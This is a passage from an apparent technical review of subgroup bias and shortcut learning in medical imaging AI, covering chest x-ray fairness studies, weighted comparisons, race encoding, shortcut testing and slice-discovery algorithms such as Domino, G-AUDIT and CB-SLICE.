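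Groups with more missed illness generally had fewer healthy patients wrongly reported as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since random noise would raise both error rates. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) describes the same pattern in a newer kind of model. The pattern is evidence against noise, but it appears whenever one group's scores run higher and everyone has the same threshold, whatever causes the higher scores.

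Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested whether the make-up of the test set was responsible. They resampled it so that the racial groups had equal size and similar ages and disease rates. These are the results for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR:

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, original test set | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
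| Sick patients reported healthy, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Sick patients reported healthy, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Healthy patients recognised, original | 75% | 74% | 80% |
| Healthy patients recognised, resampled | 74% | 73% | 77% |

Most of the gap in missed illness went away. Changing only the share of healthy patients in a group would not alter either rate at a fixed threshold, so the cause was probably age or the mix of diseases. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, appeared in 27% of white patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that the sick patients their networks missed were less likely to have an effusion. The sick Black patients may therefore have been harder cases on average.

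Resampling did not remove every gap. On CheXpert, the network caught 77% of effusions in white patients and 71% in Black patients before resampling, and 78% and 72% after. Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other collection and found similar gaps, which they took as a sign that the test sets were responsible. This is weak evidence, because healthy scans were more common among Black than white patients in both collections, so a network that had learned race as a shortcut on either one would have erred in the same direction.

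Comparing two models on the same patients is more informative. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers built on a general-purpose chest x-ray model with a network trained directly on CheXpert, scoring each by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. After resampling, the classifiers' scores for detecting effusion were 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than their average across all groups. The directly trained network had much smaller disparities. The test scans and labels were the same for both, so hard cases, poor images or wrong labels cannot fully explain the larger gap. It must come partly from the general-purpose model or from how the researchers used it, though not necessarily from a shortcut.

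Whatever causes a gap, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a triage tool should miss illness equally often in every group, because patients it wrongly reports as healthy wait longer for care. They also warn that the labels come from clinical records, which may reflect doctors' failure to diagnose illness in some groups. A model could reproduce those failures and still look accurate when scored against those labels.

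### Why the best possible model performs unequally

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) ask what gaps between subgroups to expect from an ideal predictor, which gives each case its true probability of being positive, given the inputs.

Such a model can still perform very differently across groups. Suppose half the patients in group A have a 10% risk of disease and half have a 90% risk, while in group B the risks are 40% and 60%. Both groups have a prevalence of 50%. If the model raises an alarm whenever the risk is above 50%, its sensitivity is 90% in group A and 60% in group B. No model with the same inputs could be more accurate in either group, and the gap arises because patients with and without the disease are harder to tell apart in group B.

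Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four simple ways groups can differ. The first two apply when the inputs influence the outcome, as when age and blood pressure affect the risk of a stroke. The other two apply when the condition produces the inputs, as when a collapsed lung changes an x-ray. The last column shows what a tester would have to hold equal to remove the gap when the model is ideal but does not use group membership.

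| Case | What differs between the groups | Invented example | What removes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, but not the risk for a given input | One clinic has older patients | Equal inputs |
| Outcome shift | The risk for a given input | One group has less access to treatment | Neither equal inputs nor equal labels |
| Label shift | The prevalence, but not how the disease looks | An emergency department sees more collapsed lungs | Equal labels |
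| Presentation shift | How the disease looks, but not the prevalence | A disease looks different in children | Neither equal inputs nor equal labels |

Real data often combine these cases. In none of them does ideal prediction guarantee equal performance.

Group membership may also be useful information. In the bell curve example, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 2 in both groups. If prevalence is 50% in group A and 10% in group B, a threshold of 1 gives a sensitivity and specificity of 84% in each. An ideal model that used group membership would have a higher threshold in group B, where illness is rarer. If it raised an alarm only when illness was more likely than not, that threshold would be 1 + ln(9)/2, or about 2.1. Accuracy in group B would rise from 84% to 93%, but sensitivity would fall to 46%.

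Whether this model has learned a proxy depends on the intended target. The model is working as intended if the developers want the probability of illness given all available information, but if they want it to detect visible signs of illness, group membership is a proxy.

The discussion so far assumes that the data represent the population. *Selection bias* arises when some people are more likely than others to enter the data. If selection depends only on the inputs and the group, an ideal model that uses both remains correct for the whole population, but if selection depends on both the outcome and the group, the comparison between subgroups may be invalid.

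In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, sick people entered the data with a probability of 0.5 in one group and 0.25 in the other, while healthy people in both groups entered with a probability of 0.8. Of the people in the data whose true risk is 50%, 38% are sick in the first group (0.25/0.65) and 24% in the second (0.125/0.525). A model that fits these data perfectly will underestimate the risk in both groups, and more so in the second, but its scores will look correct on any test set selected in the same way. To correct for this, a tester has to know something about how people entered the data.

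### Weighting the comparison

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the usual one. Like the matching used on hip x-rays, it evens out a difference between groups, but it keeps every case. For each group, it works as follows:

1. Choose a control variable V, such as the size of the collapse.
2. For every case in the whole test set, estimate the probability that a case with that value of V belongs to the group.
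3. Calculate the model's performance on the whole test set, using these probabilities as weights. The weighted test set then has the same distribution of V as the group.
4. Subtract the result from the model's actual performance in the group.

Suppose a model catches 95% of large collapses and 60% of small ones in every department. Small collapses make up 70% of cases in the emergency department and 20% on the wards, so sensitivity is 70.5% in the emergency department and 88% on the wards. If we reweight the whole test set to match the emergency department's mix of small and large collapses, overall sensitivity is also 70.5%, so the size of the collapses explains the gap.

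If weighting by the size of the collapse removes a gap between subgroups, one subgroup probably has harder cases. If weighting by the presence of a drain removes it, the model may be relying on drains. When small collapses rarely have drains, weighting by either variable may remove most of the gap, so the tester needs small collapses with drains and large ones without.

We can check whether the weighted difference is zero with a form of *conditional independence test*. The hypothesis is that, among cases with the same V, knowing the group tells us nothing more about the model's score and the true label. If V is the model's full input, and the model does not use the group separately, the test checks whether the group helps predict the label once the input is known. If V is the model's score, it checks whether patients with the same score have the same risk in every group.

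Pfohl and colleagues used models to predict whether people in California census data earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Weighting by the inputs explained more of the racial and ethnic gaps for income than for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved the insurance predictions for nearly all groups, which suggests that the original insurance models lacked some relevant information.

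These tests are imperfect ways to find proxies. A model that detects only drains would pass the first test under covariate shift because it gives identical images identical scores, so the test does not distinguish it from a good model whose groups have different inputs. A poor model can also pass the test based on scores. Choosing V requires causal assumptions that the test set alone may not be enough to check. If the group can be predicted almost perfectly from the inputs, weighting by them compares each group mostly with itself, so the difference will be close to zero whatever the model has learned.

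### Reading race from an x-ray

Medical images often reveal which group a patient belongs to. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believed was impossible. On data from other hospitals, the networks had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for x-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

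The researchers tried to find out which features the networks used. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference, and in most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. Networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels.

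The result may not hold for every type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from heart ultrasound videos. The race predictions also worked poorly at other institutions and seemed to depend on characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations.

If a network trained to detect disease has also learned to distinguish racial groups, it could use race as a shortcut. Researchers usually check for this by freezing the trained network, replacing its last layer, and training the new layer to predict race. High accuracy shows that the network *encodes* race, meaning its internal features contain enough information to predict it. Glocker and colleagues point out in their study of encoding that high accuracy does not show that the original last layer used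 that information.

Suppose a network has two internal features, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently and by the same amount. Its disease score is x₁ + x₂, and race depends on x₁ − x₂. A new last layer can predict race perfectly from the two features, but the disease score is uncorrelated with x₁ − x₂, which can change without changing the score. Being able to predict race from a network's features therefore does not show that its disease score uses race. If no new last layer can predict race, though, the original one probably does not use it.

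Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the encoding of patient characteristics separately from their use. They extracted internal features from six general-purpose image models for 230,697 chest x-rays and trained simple classifiers on those features to detect ten findings. They then subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic, retrained the classifiers and recorded the drop in AUROC.

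| Characteristic | How well the features predict it (AUROC) | Average drop after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the data best predicted the drop, and the characteristic that was easiest to read mattered least.

Removing race also left the average gap in AUROC between four racial groups almost unchanged (0.070 instead of 0.071). This suggests that the classifiers' use of race did not cause that gap. The result is weaker evidence about shortcuts in general, because a shortcut that shifts all of a group's scores by the same amount would not affect AUROC within the group. Kim and colleagues found larger racial gaps in specificity, of about 0.14 to 0.17. The method also removes only linear information. A small neural network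 could still predict sex and race from what remained, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91, so a more complex disease classifier might have used the remaining information.

### Do models that encode more perform less equally?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for a link between how strongly models encode demographic attributes and how large their performance gaps are. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four findings, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points. For "no finding", they compared how often the networks reported sick patients as healthy in each subgroup. For the other three findings, they compared how often the networks missed the disease.

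The gaps between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 were as large as 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks used demographic shortcuts. The correlations fit that explanation but do not establish it, because a change in training settings can affect both the encoding of demographic attributes and the gaps. Some of the training methods reduced the gaps without much loss in AUROC. One was group DRO, the method from the Waterbirds experiments. It directly reduces the error of the worst group, so it would be expected to work whether the gap came from a shortcut or from neglect of a difficult group. Another, adversarial training, penalises the network for encoding the attribute,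 so its success is better evidence of a shortcut.

### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues varied the encoding deliberately. Their method, shortcut testing, starts with a network that has one output for the disease and a second for an attribute such as age. For effusion in the NIH collection, it went as follows:

1. Train the network on both outputs, multiplying the age output's influence on the shared features by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, a negative one removes information about age, and zero gives an ordinary disease model.
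2. Repeat this for 25 factors, with five networks for each, to get 125 networks.
3. Freeze each network and train a new last layer to predict age. The average error in years shows how strongly the network encodes age. A network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years, and always guessing the average age by 13.6.
4. Measure how much each network's true-positive and false-positive rates change with the patient's age.
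5. Discard networks with an AUROC below 0.8, then calculate the rank correlation between the age error and this inequality. If networks that encode less age information are also fairer, the correlation is negative, which indicates a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues checked the method by changing the training data. In the original collection, patients with an effusion were about three years older on average than those without. They dropped selected patients to increase this difference to 11.2 years in one version and remove it in another.

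| Training data | Correlation between age error and inequality | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Larger age difference | −0.67 | less than 0.001 |
| No age difference | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The method found a strong shortcut when the researchers had encouraged one, and none when they had removed the reason for it. The experiment also gives the clearest evidence that a network can encode information without using it. Among networks that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, and by 47% after training on the data with the larger age difference.

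In another test, on race and enlarged hearts in CheXpert, networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.47). Some networks that encoded it less were fairer and just as accurate, so the shortcut seemed to bring no benefit.

The skin-disease model described earlier is a less clear case. Brown and colleagues found no sign of an age shortcut in it. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and performance differed by up to 53% per decade, but the correlation was only −0.18 (p = 0.07). That is close to the −0.22 they counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and the main difference is that only the effusion result was significant at the 5% level. The test shows that changing the encoding of age had little effect on the inequality, but it does not rule out a weak shortcut.

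A tester could use the same procedure for a drain or a scanner, varying how strongly the network encodes the suspected proxy and measuring the gap in sensitivity. But this requires labels for the proxy and the ability to retrain the model many times. An outside auditor, or a hospital that has bought a finished product, will rarely have either. Strong negative factors can also damage the features needed to detect the disease, so a model with a smaller gap may be worse overall. In the original effusion data, making the networks encode age less strongly made them slightly fairer but lowered their overall performance.

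### Equal performance with a proxy

The opposite mistake is to see no gap and conclude that the model has learned the intended target. The pure drain detector, for example, performs identically on men and women if drains are equally common in both. Larger samples would only confirm that its performance is equal. Weighting cannot help, because there is no gap to explain, and shortcut testing for sex would find nothing.

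Training a model to perform equally across known groups does not solve this problem. If a developer adjusts the drain detector until its error rates are the same for men and women, it may still rely on drains as much as before. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods for separating disease features from a confounder and found differences in the models' internal features that classification scores did not show.

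Error rates that are equal in one test set may also differ in another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on CheXpert that reported sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of about three points. In five of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, the models with the smallest gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps than the others at other hospitals. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in the original data.

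## Finding subgroups that nobody labelled

A tester can split results by chest drain or by scanner only if someone has recorded which images show a drain or which scanner produced them, and often nobody has. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it *hidden stratification* when a dataset contains *hidden subgroups*, which are unlabelled but affect the model's performance. They describe three ways to look for such groups: listing and labelling the important ones in advance, having an expert review the model's mistakes, or having an algorithm sort the cases into groups.

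### Lists, inspections and clusters

In *schema completion*, a specialist lists in advance the subgroups that a broad label covers, and someone then marks them in the test set. The training set, which is usually much larger, doesn't need subgroup labels.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on MURA, a collection of bone and joint x-rays that has only two labels, normal and abnormal. Their model had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, but 0.98 on images showing hardware and 0.76 on images of degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the images with degenerative disease were originally labelled abnormal, so wrong labels may explain part of the low score.

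A list of subgroups covers only the failures its author thought of. It also goes out of date when a new treatment leaves a new kind of mark on images. Nobody can label every combination of diagnosis, severity, age and equipment.

*Error auditing* does not need the list. An expert looks through the model's misses and false alarms for something they share, then labels only the subgroups that look suspicious. This is how the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. It works only if the expert recognises the pattern, and a rare subgroup may contribute too few errors to form one. Suppose a subgroup makes up 1% of the positive cases, and the model misses half of them and 10% of the rest. The subgroup then accounts for about 5% of the misses, so an expert who looked at 40 misses would see about two from that subgroup.

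To automate the search, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used *k-means clustering*, which sorts cases into k groups so that each case is close to the average of its group. They clustered the scans showing collapsed lungs by the values in the network's last layer before its output, with k from two to five. They chose two large clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the scans in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster.

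The same procedure failed on MURA, where hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. The chest x-rays were probably easier because the network relied partly on drains, so its last layer had to carry information about them. Even there, someone had to look at the scans in each cluster and work out what they had in common.

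### Ranking the attributes in a data set

An audit can also start before anyone has trained a model. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* described G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA that ranks a data set's recorded attributes by how easily a model could use them as shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images, to text and tables.

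An attribute is a likely shortcut if it has both utility and detectability. *Utility* is the amount of information that the attribute A gives about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left once we know the attribute. In the invented test set of 10,000 chest scans, the uncertainty about whether a lung has collapsed is 0.47 bits. Knowing whether the scan shows a drain reduces it to 0.18 bits, so the drain has a utility of 0.29 bits. (Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the figure for the number of categories and for chance.)

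*Detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. A network might predict age indirectly, by recognising a disease that is more common in older people. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate predictor for each value of the label, so that all the images given to a predictor have the same diagnosis.

They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with cancer as the target.

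| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three have no medical meaning, but they may indicate which clinic or camera produced the image. Networks could predict each image's original height and width even after the researchers had resized them all to the same dimensions. A fairness check by age, sex and skin colour would have left out all three.

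To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues gave the images an artificial mark with about the same utility as these attributes. They trained a network on the marked images and tested it on images where the mark was on the wrong class. The AUROC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the mark still matched the training data. This is roughly a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and its relationship to the disease was completely reversed.

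G-AUDIT shows what a model could exploit, but not what any particular model has learned. A genuine symptom would also have high utility and detectability, so an expert has to decide which attributes are legitimate. Its main limitation is that it can rank only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT would have found problems like the chest drains more efficiently than manual inspection did, but the drain labels existed only because a radiologist had already become suspicious and added them.

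### How Domino groups the cases

Algorithms for *subgroup discovery*, also called slice discovery, need no record of the subgroups. One of the best known is Domino. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, give the example of a car detector that performs poorly on vintage cars. Domino would look for such a group as follows:

1. Run each test image through a large pretrained network, such as CLIP, to get an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. This network is separate from the model under test.
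2. Shorten the embeddings with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
3. Fit a *mixture model*, which treats each case as coming from one of several clusters. Each cluster has its own size, its own bell-shaped spread of embeddings and its own mix of labels and predictions.
4. Calculate the probability that each case belongs to each cluster, and use it to assign the cases.
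5. Describe each cluster. CLIP can embed text as well as images, so the algorithm can search for phrases whose embeddings are close to those of the cluster.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write the quantity to maximise in the third step as

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ,

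where Sⱼ is cluster j, and uᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, true label and prediction for case i. The sum is large when every case has some cluster in which its appearance, label and prediction are all typical. For example, a cluster might contain vintage cars that the model classified as something else.

The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. Suppose two clusters are the same size, and a scan's embedding is three times as likely in cluster A as in cluster B, but its label and prediction together are 1.2 times as likely in B. With γ = 1, the scan is 2.5 times as likely to belong to A. With γ = 10, it is about twice as likely to belong to B, because 1.2¹⁰ is about 6.2, roughly double the embedding's factor of 3.

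### Fifteen subgroups of chest x-rays

Bissoto and colleagues tested subgroup discovery on 223,228 chest x-rays from CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with unusually detailed records about patients and images. They trained a network to detect enlarged hearts on 178,684 x-rays, fitted 15 clusters on another 22,263, and measured performance on the remaining 22,281. They left the true label out of Domino's objective so that a hospital could assign new patients to clusters before knowing their diagnosis.

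For comparison, they also split the test set by 17 recorded properties, such as sex, age group, race, view and the presence of other diseases.

| | 15 discovered subgroups | 17 subgroups from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 95% |
| Sensitivity | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
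| AUROC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The abstract gives 90% as the highest accuracy in a discovered subgroup, but the detailed results include one with 92%. The maximum values for the subgroups from the records are also slightly higher in the detailed results than in the text. Two specificities for those subgroups, 10% for patients with fluid in the lungs and 3% for patients with a lung lesion, must be misprints, because they are incompatible with the accuracies of 80% and 92%.

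Bissoto and colleagues compared each subgroup with all the other test images and applied a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 discovered subgroups and 8 of the 17 others. Sensitivity differed significantly in 7 of the discovered subgroups and 6 of the others.

They then checked which recorded properties were unusually common or rare in each discovered subgroup. The strongest associations were with how the x-ray was taken, for example from the front or the side. Associations with sex were mild. Pacific Islander was the only ethnicity with a significant association, and that was in one subgroup.

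That subgroup, A10, had the second-lowest accuracy, at 76%. Its images tended to have high model scores and to show a pacemaker. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, but the researchers noticed the same pattern when they looked at the images. They suggest that the network relied on pacemakers, which would be a natural proxy for an enlarged heart.

To test whether this information was useful, they retrained the network with group DRO, using membership of A10 as the group label. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With only 200 images, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. The difference is somewhat more certain because both networks classified the same images, but it is still weak evidence of an improvement.

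The results for other subgroups had no clear explanation. A1 and A13 had similar profiles but accuracies of 91% and 85%. A4 and A14 both contained many images with tubes, lines or other devices, but their sensitivities were 39% and 15%. The estimate for A4 has a margin of 18 points, so the true difference could be small. Bissoto and colleagues recommend that specialists examine the images in such groups. Even if the specialists find nothing in common, a hospital could send new patients in groups where the model performs poorly to a doctor instead of relying on the model.

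The subgroups also depended on the embedding. When the researchers replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a similar network trained on medical images and text, the performance gaps were about as large but the subgroups changed. Four were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before, and another contained mostly older patients. The link with body-mass index disappeared. A clustering is therefore one of many possible ways to divide the images, and its boundaries need not match real categories of patients.

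### A check with planted artefacts

The true subgroups in real data are unknown, so Bissoto and colleagues also created a data set with known hidden subgroups. They added two artefacts to chest x-rays: bright vertical lines and a hospital tag in the bottom left corner. Each artefact appeared independently in 80% of images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others, so 64% of the enlarged-heart images and 4% of the others had both. In the test set, each artefact was equally common in both classes.

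The researchers pretended to know about the lines but not the tag. Splitting by the lines revealed a performance gap but missed the much larger differences between the four combinations of artefacts. The algorithm had no information about either artefact, yet it found clusters corresponding to all four combinations, and the model's accuracy on each cluster was close to its accuracy on the matching combination.

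This shows that the method can find a proxy under favourable conditions. The artefacts were easy to see and strongly affected the network's predictions, so both the embeddings and the predictions helped separate the groups. A thin catheter that changes the score only slightly would be harder to find.

### When the clusters are built from the model's scores

Subgroup A5 had the lowest accuracy in the study, at 61%, with a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity of 2% and an AUROC of 0.67. Its only distinctive property was that the network gave its images high scores.

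These figures result largely from how the algorithm formed the group. The network's predictions are one of the inputs to the clustering, so the algorithm can group images with high scores, nearly all of which will be above the alarm threshold. The network then flags almost every enlarged heart in the group and raises a false alarm on almost every normal one, whatever the images show.

We can estimate how much of A5's poor performance this would explain. Suppose the network's scores follow one bell curve for patients with an enlarged heart and another for everyone else. We can choose the curves to match its overall results: an AUROC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 47%, a specificity of 94% and a prevalence of about 15%. If we now group all the patients above the alarm threshold, we get these results:

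| | All flagged patients in the bell-curve model | Subgroup A5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 98% |
| Specificity | 0% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 59% | 61% |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The bell-curve model has no hidden subgroups, but sorting its patients by score alone gives almost the same figures. The AUROC also falls, even though it does not depend on the threshold, because the group leaves out the easy comparisons between very high and very low scores.

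Bissoto and colleagues describe the network as overconfident on A5. To show that, they would need to compare the network's average score in the group with the share of patients there who truly have an enlarged heart, about 61%. If the two are equal, the network is appropriately uncertain about a set of difficult cases.

The same problem affects groups with low scores. Subgroup A11, which was associated with negative predictions, had a sensitivity of 17% and a specificity of 97%. Even A10, the pacemaker group, had an AUROC of 0.87, slightly above the network's overall figure. A pacemaker shortcut would produce A10's high sensitivity and low specificity, but we would expect the same pattern in any group with raised scores.

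Bissoto and colleagues fitted the clusters on one set of images and measured performance on another. This protects against chance findings but does not remove the circularity, because the algorithm also uses the network's predictions to assign the new images to clusters. Images with high scores therefore end up together again.

In an earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) increased γ, the weight given to the predictions. The performance gaps widened, at first without the subgroups becoming less coherent. They chose γ = 10 for chest x-rays and γ = 50 for skin lesions. With γ = 50, one subgroup of skin lesions had an accuracy of 5%. It contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers, so the network must have raised false alarms on nearly all the harmless ones. With so much weight on the predictions, the algorithm could have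 grouped these harmless lesions together mainly because they were false alarms.

The clusters are still useful for generating suspicions, because they collect similar-looking mistakes for an expert to examine. Domino's original objective includes the true labels for that purpose. But a cluster's error rate does not measure the performance gap between kinds of patients.

A tester can avoid the circularity by naming the property that the images seem to share, labelling new data for it without looking at the model's scores, and splitting the data by that label. For A10, this would mean labelling a few hundred more x-rays for pacemakers and comparing sensitivity and specificity between x-rays with and without one. It would also help to repeat the clustering with γ = 0, so that only the embeddings determine the groups, and to compare the results with a simple split by score.

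### Benchmarks with known failures

Researchers usually compare discovery algorithms on models with known failures. *Domino* (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) accurately identified 36% of 1,235 known subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It also generated the exact name of the subgroup in 35% of settings.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same benchmark to compare Domino with two other existing algorithms, Spotlight and PlaneSpot (Plumb and colleagues), and with the paper's own algorithm, MCSD. The benchmark covers three kinds of failure: the model learned a misleading correlation, the subgroup was rare in training, or its training labels were noisy. The score, *precision@10*, is the share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered group that belong to the known failing subgroup.

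| Algorithm | Misleading correlation | Rare subgroup | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

The two best algorithms did worst on misleading correlations, the failures most relevant to shortcut learning. Even with MCSD, more than half of the ten most typical cases came from outside the failing subgroup.

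MCSD links each case to those with the most similar embeddings, then looks for a set of cases with high errors and many links to one another. It gives each case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the model's error on case i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if case j is among the nearest neighbours of case i and 0 otherwise, and λ controls the importance of the links. A limit on the total weight keeps the group small. Because the algorithm needs only the size of each error, it also works for tasks other than classification.

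Such benchmarks can test only for subgroups that someone has already labelled. Yu and colleagues point out that an algorithm would get no credit for finding a real but unlabelled failure.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on chest x-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with 100 runs per setting. In each run, they trained a network on 1,000 images in a way that made it fail on a chosen group, then tested it on 300 images, 20% of which were from that group. For the correlation test, they trained it to detect collapsed lungs on data where tubes and other devices were associated with healthy lungs.

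With image embeddings, Domino's precision was 57% for the correlation, while 47% of all the network's mistakes had the chosen property. For a rare group, the figures were 62% and 30%. For noisy labels, both were 67%, so clustering was no better than picking mistakes at random.

Adding information about how each image was taken raised precision on the correlation test to 64%. Using that information alone gave 91% precision in the rare-group test, but the information included the property that defined the failing group, which was whether the x-ray showed the chest from the side. In the noisy-label test, the same information alone gave only 36%, and more than half of the runs found no valid group. All the versions improved when the failing group made up 30% of the test set.

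Liu and colleagues also looked for words that were more common in the radiology reports and image records of a failing cluster than in those of correctly classified cases from the same class. In the correlation test, these included "tube" and "line", which would have given an expert a good hint.

### Named concepts and predicted records

Some newer methods describe failures using concepts that people chose in advance. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Researchers can then change one concept and see how the final prediction changes.

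CB-SLICE analyzes only the cases that the model got wrong. It selects the concepts that most affect the predictions in these cases, then clusters the cases by the model's scores for those concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most strongly determine whether a case belongs to it.

On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE's precision@10 was 78% or 83%, depending on the concept model's training method, compared with 72% and 62% for Domino. The difference was larger across whole clusters. Cases from the correct failing group made up 70% to 76% of CB-SLICE's matching clusters and 17% to 24% of Domino's.

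The method also found a more specific failure than the usual split by background. About 80% of landbirds on water were classified correctly, so the background alone did not explain the mistakes. One cluster consisted of landbirds that the model wrongly described as medium-sized. In the data, about 94% of medium-sized birds, and all of those with a lake background, were waterbirds, so medium size and a lake background together strongly favoured the wrong answer.

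However, Konforti and colleagues gave the model labels for the backgrounds as well as for 112 features of the birds, so the proxy was already on the list of concepts. CB-SLICE can find which labelled concepts, alone or together, lead to mistakes, but it would have much more difficulty with a concept that nobody had listed. It also clusters only the mistakes, so a tester still needs the correctly classified cases to find out how often the model fails on, say, medium-sized landbirds.

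*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which a hospital knows which attributes matter but has no record of them for most images. Its method, CAPRA, trains networks to predict attributes from the image, such as age group, image quality or view. It then calibrates the predictions on a small set of images with complete records so that, for example, about 80% of the images given an 80% probability of having an attribute do have it. A tester can then split the results by the predicted attributes.

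Li and colleagues compared the groups formed by CAPRA with the recorded attribute on which the model's performance varied most. They did the same for groups based on the images alone and for those formed by ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions a model relies on.

| Images | CAPRA | Images alone | ExMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 83.3% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| Skin lesions | 81.7% | 29.1% | 27.8% |
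| Chest x-rays | 70.5% | 72.2% | 84.2% |

CAPRA did much better on the first two data sets, but it alone used networks that had learned to predict these very attributes. On chest x-rays, where the attribute was the direction of the x-ray beam, it did worst. The most important attribute also varied, from age on retinal images to the lesion's place on the body in dermatology, so a list of attributes that works in one field may not work in another.

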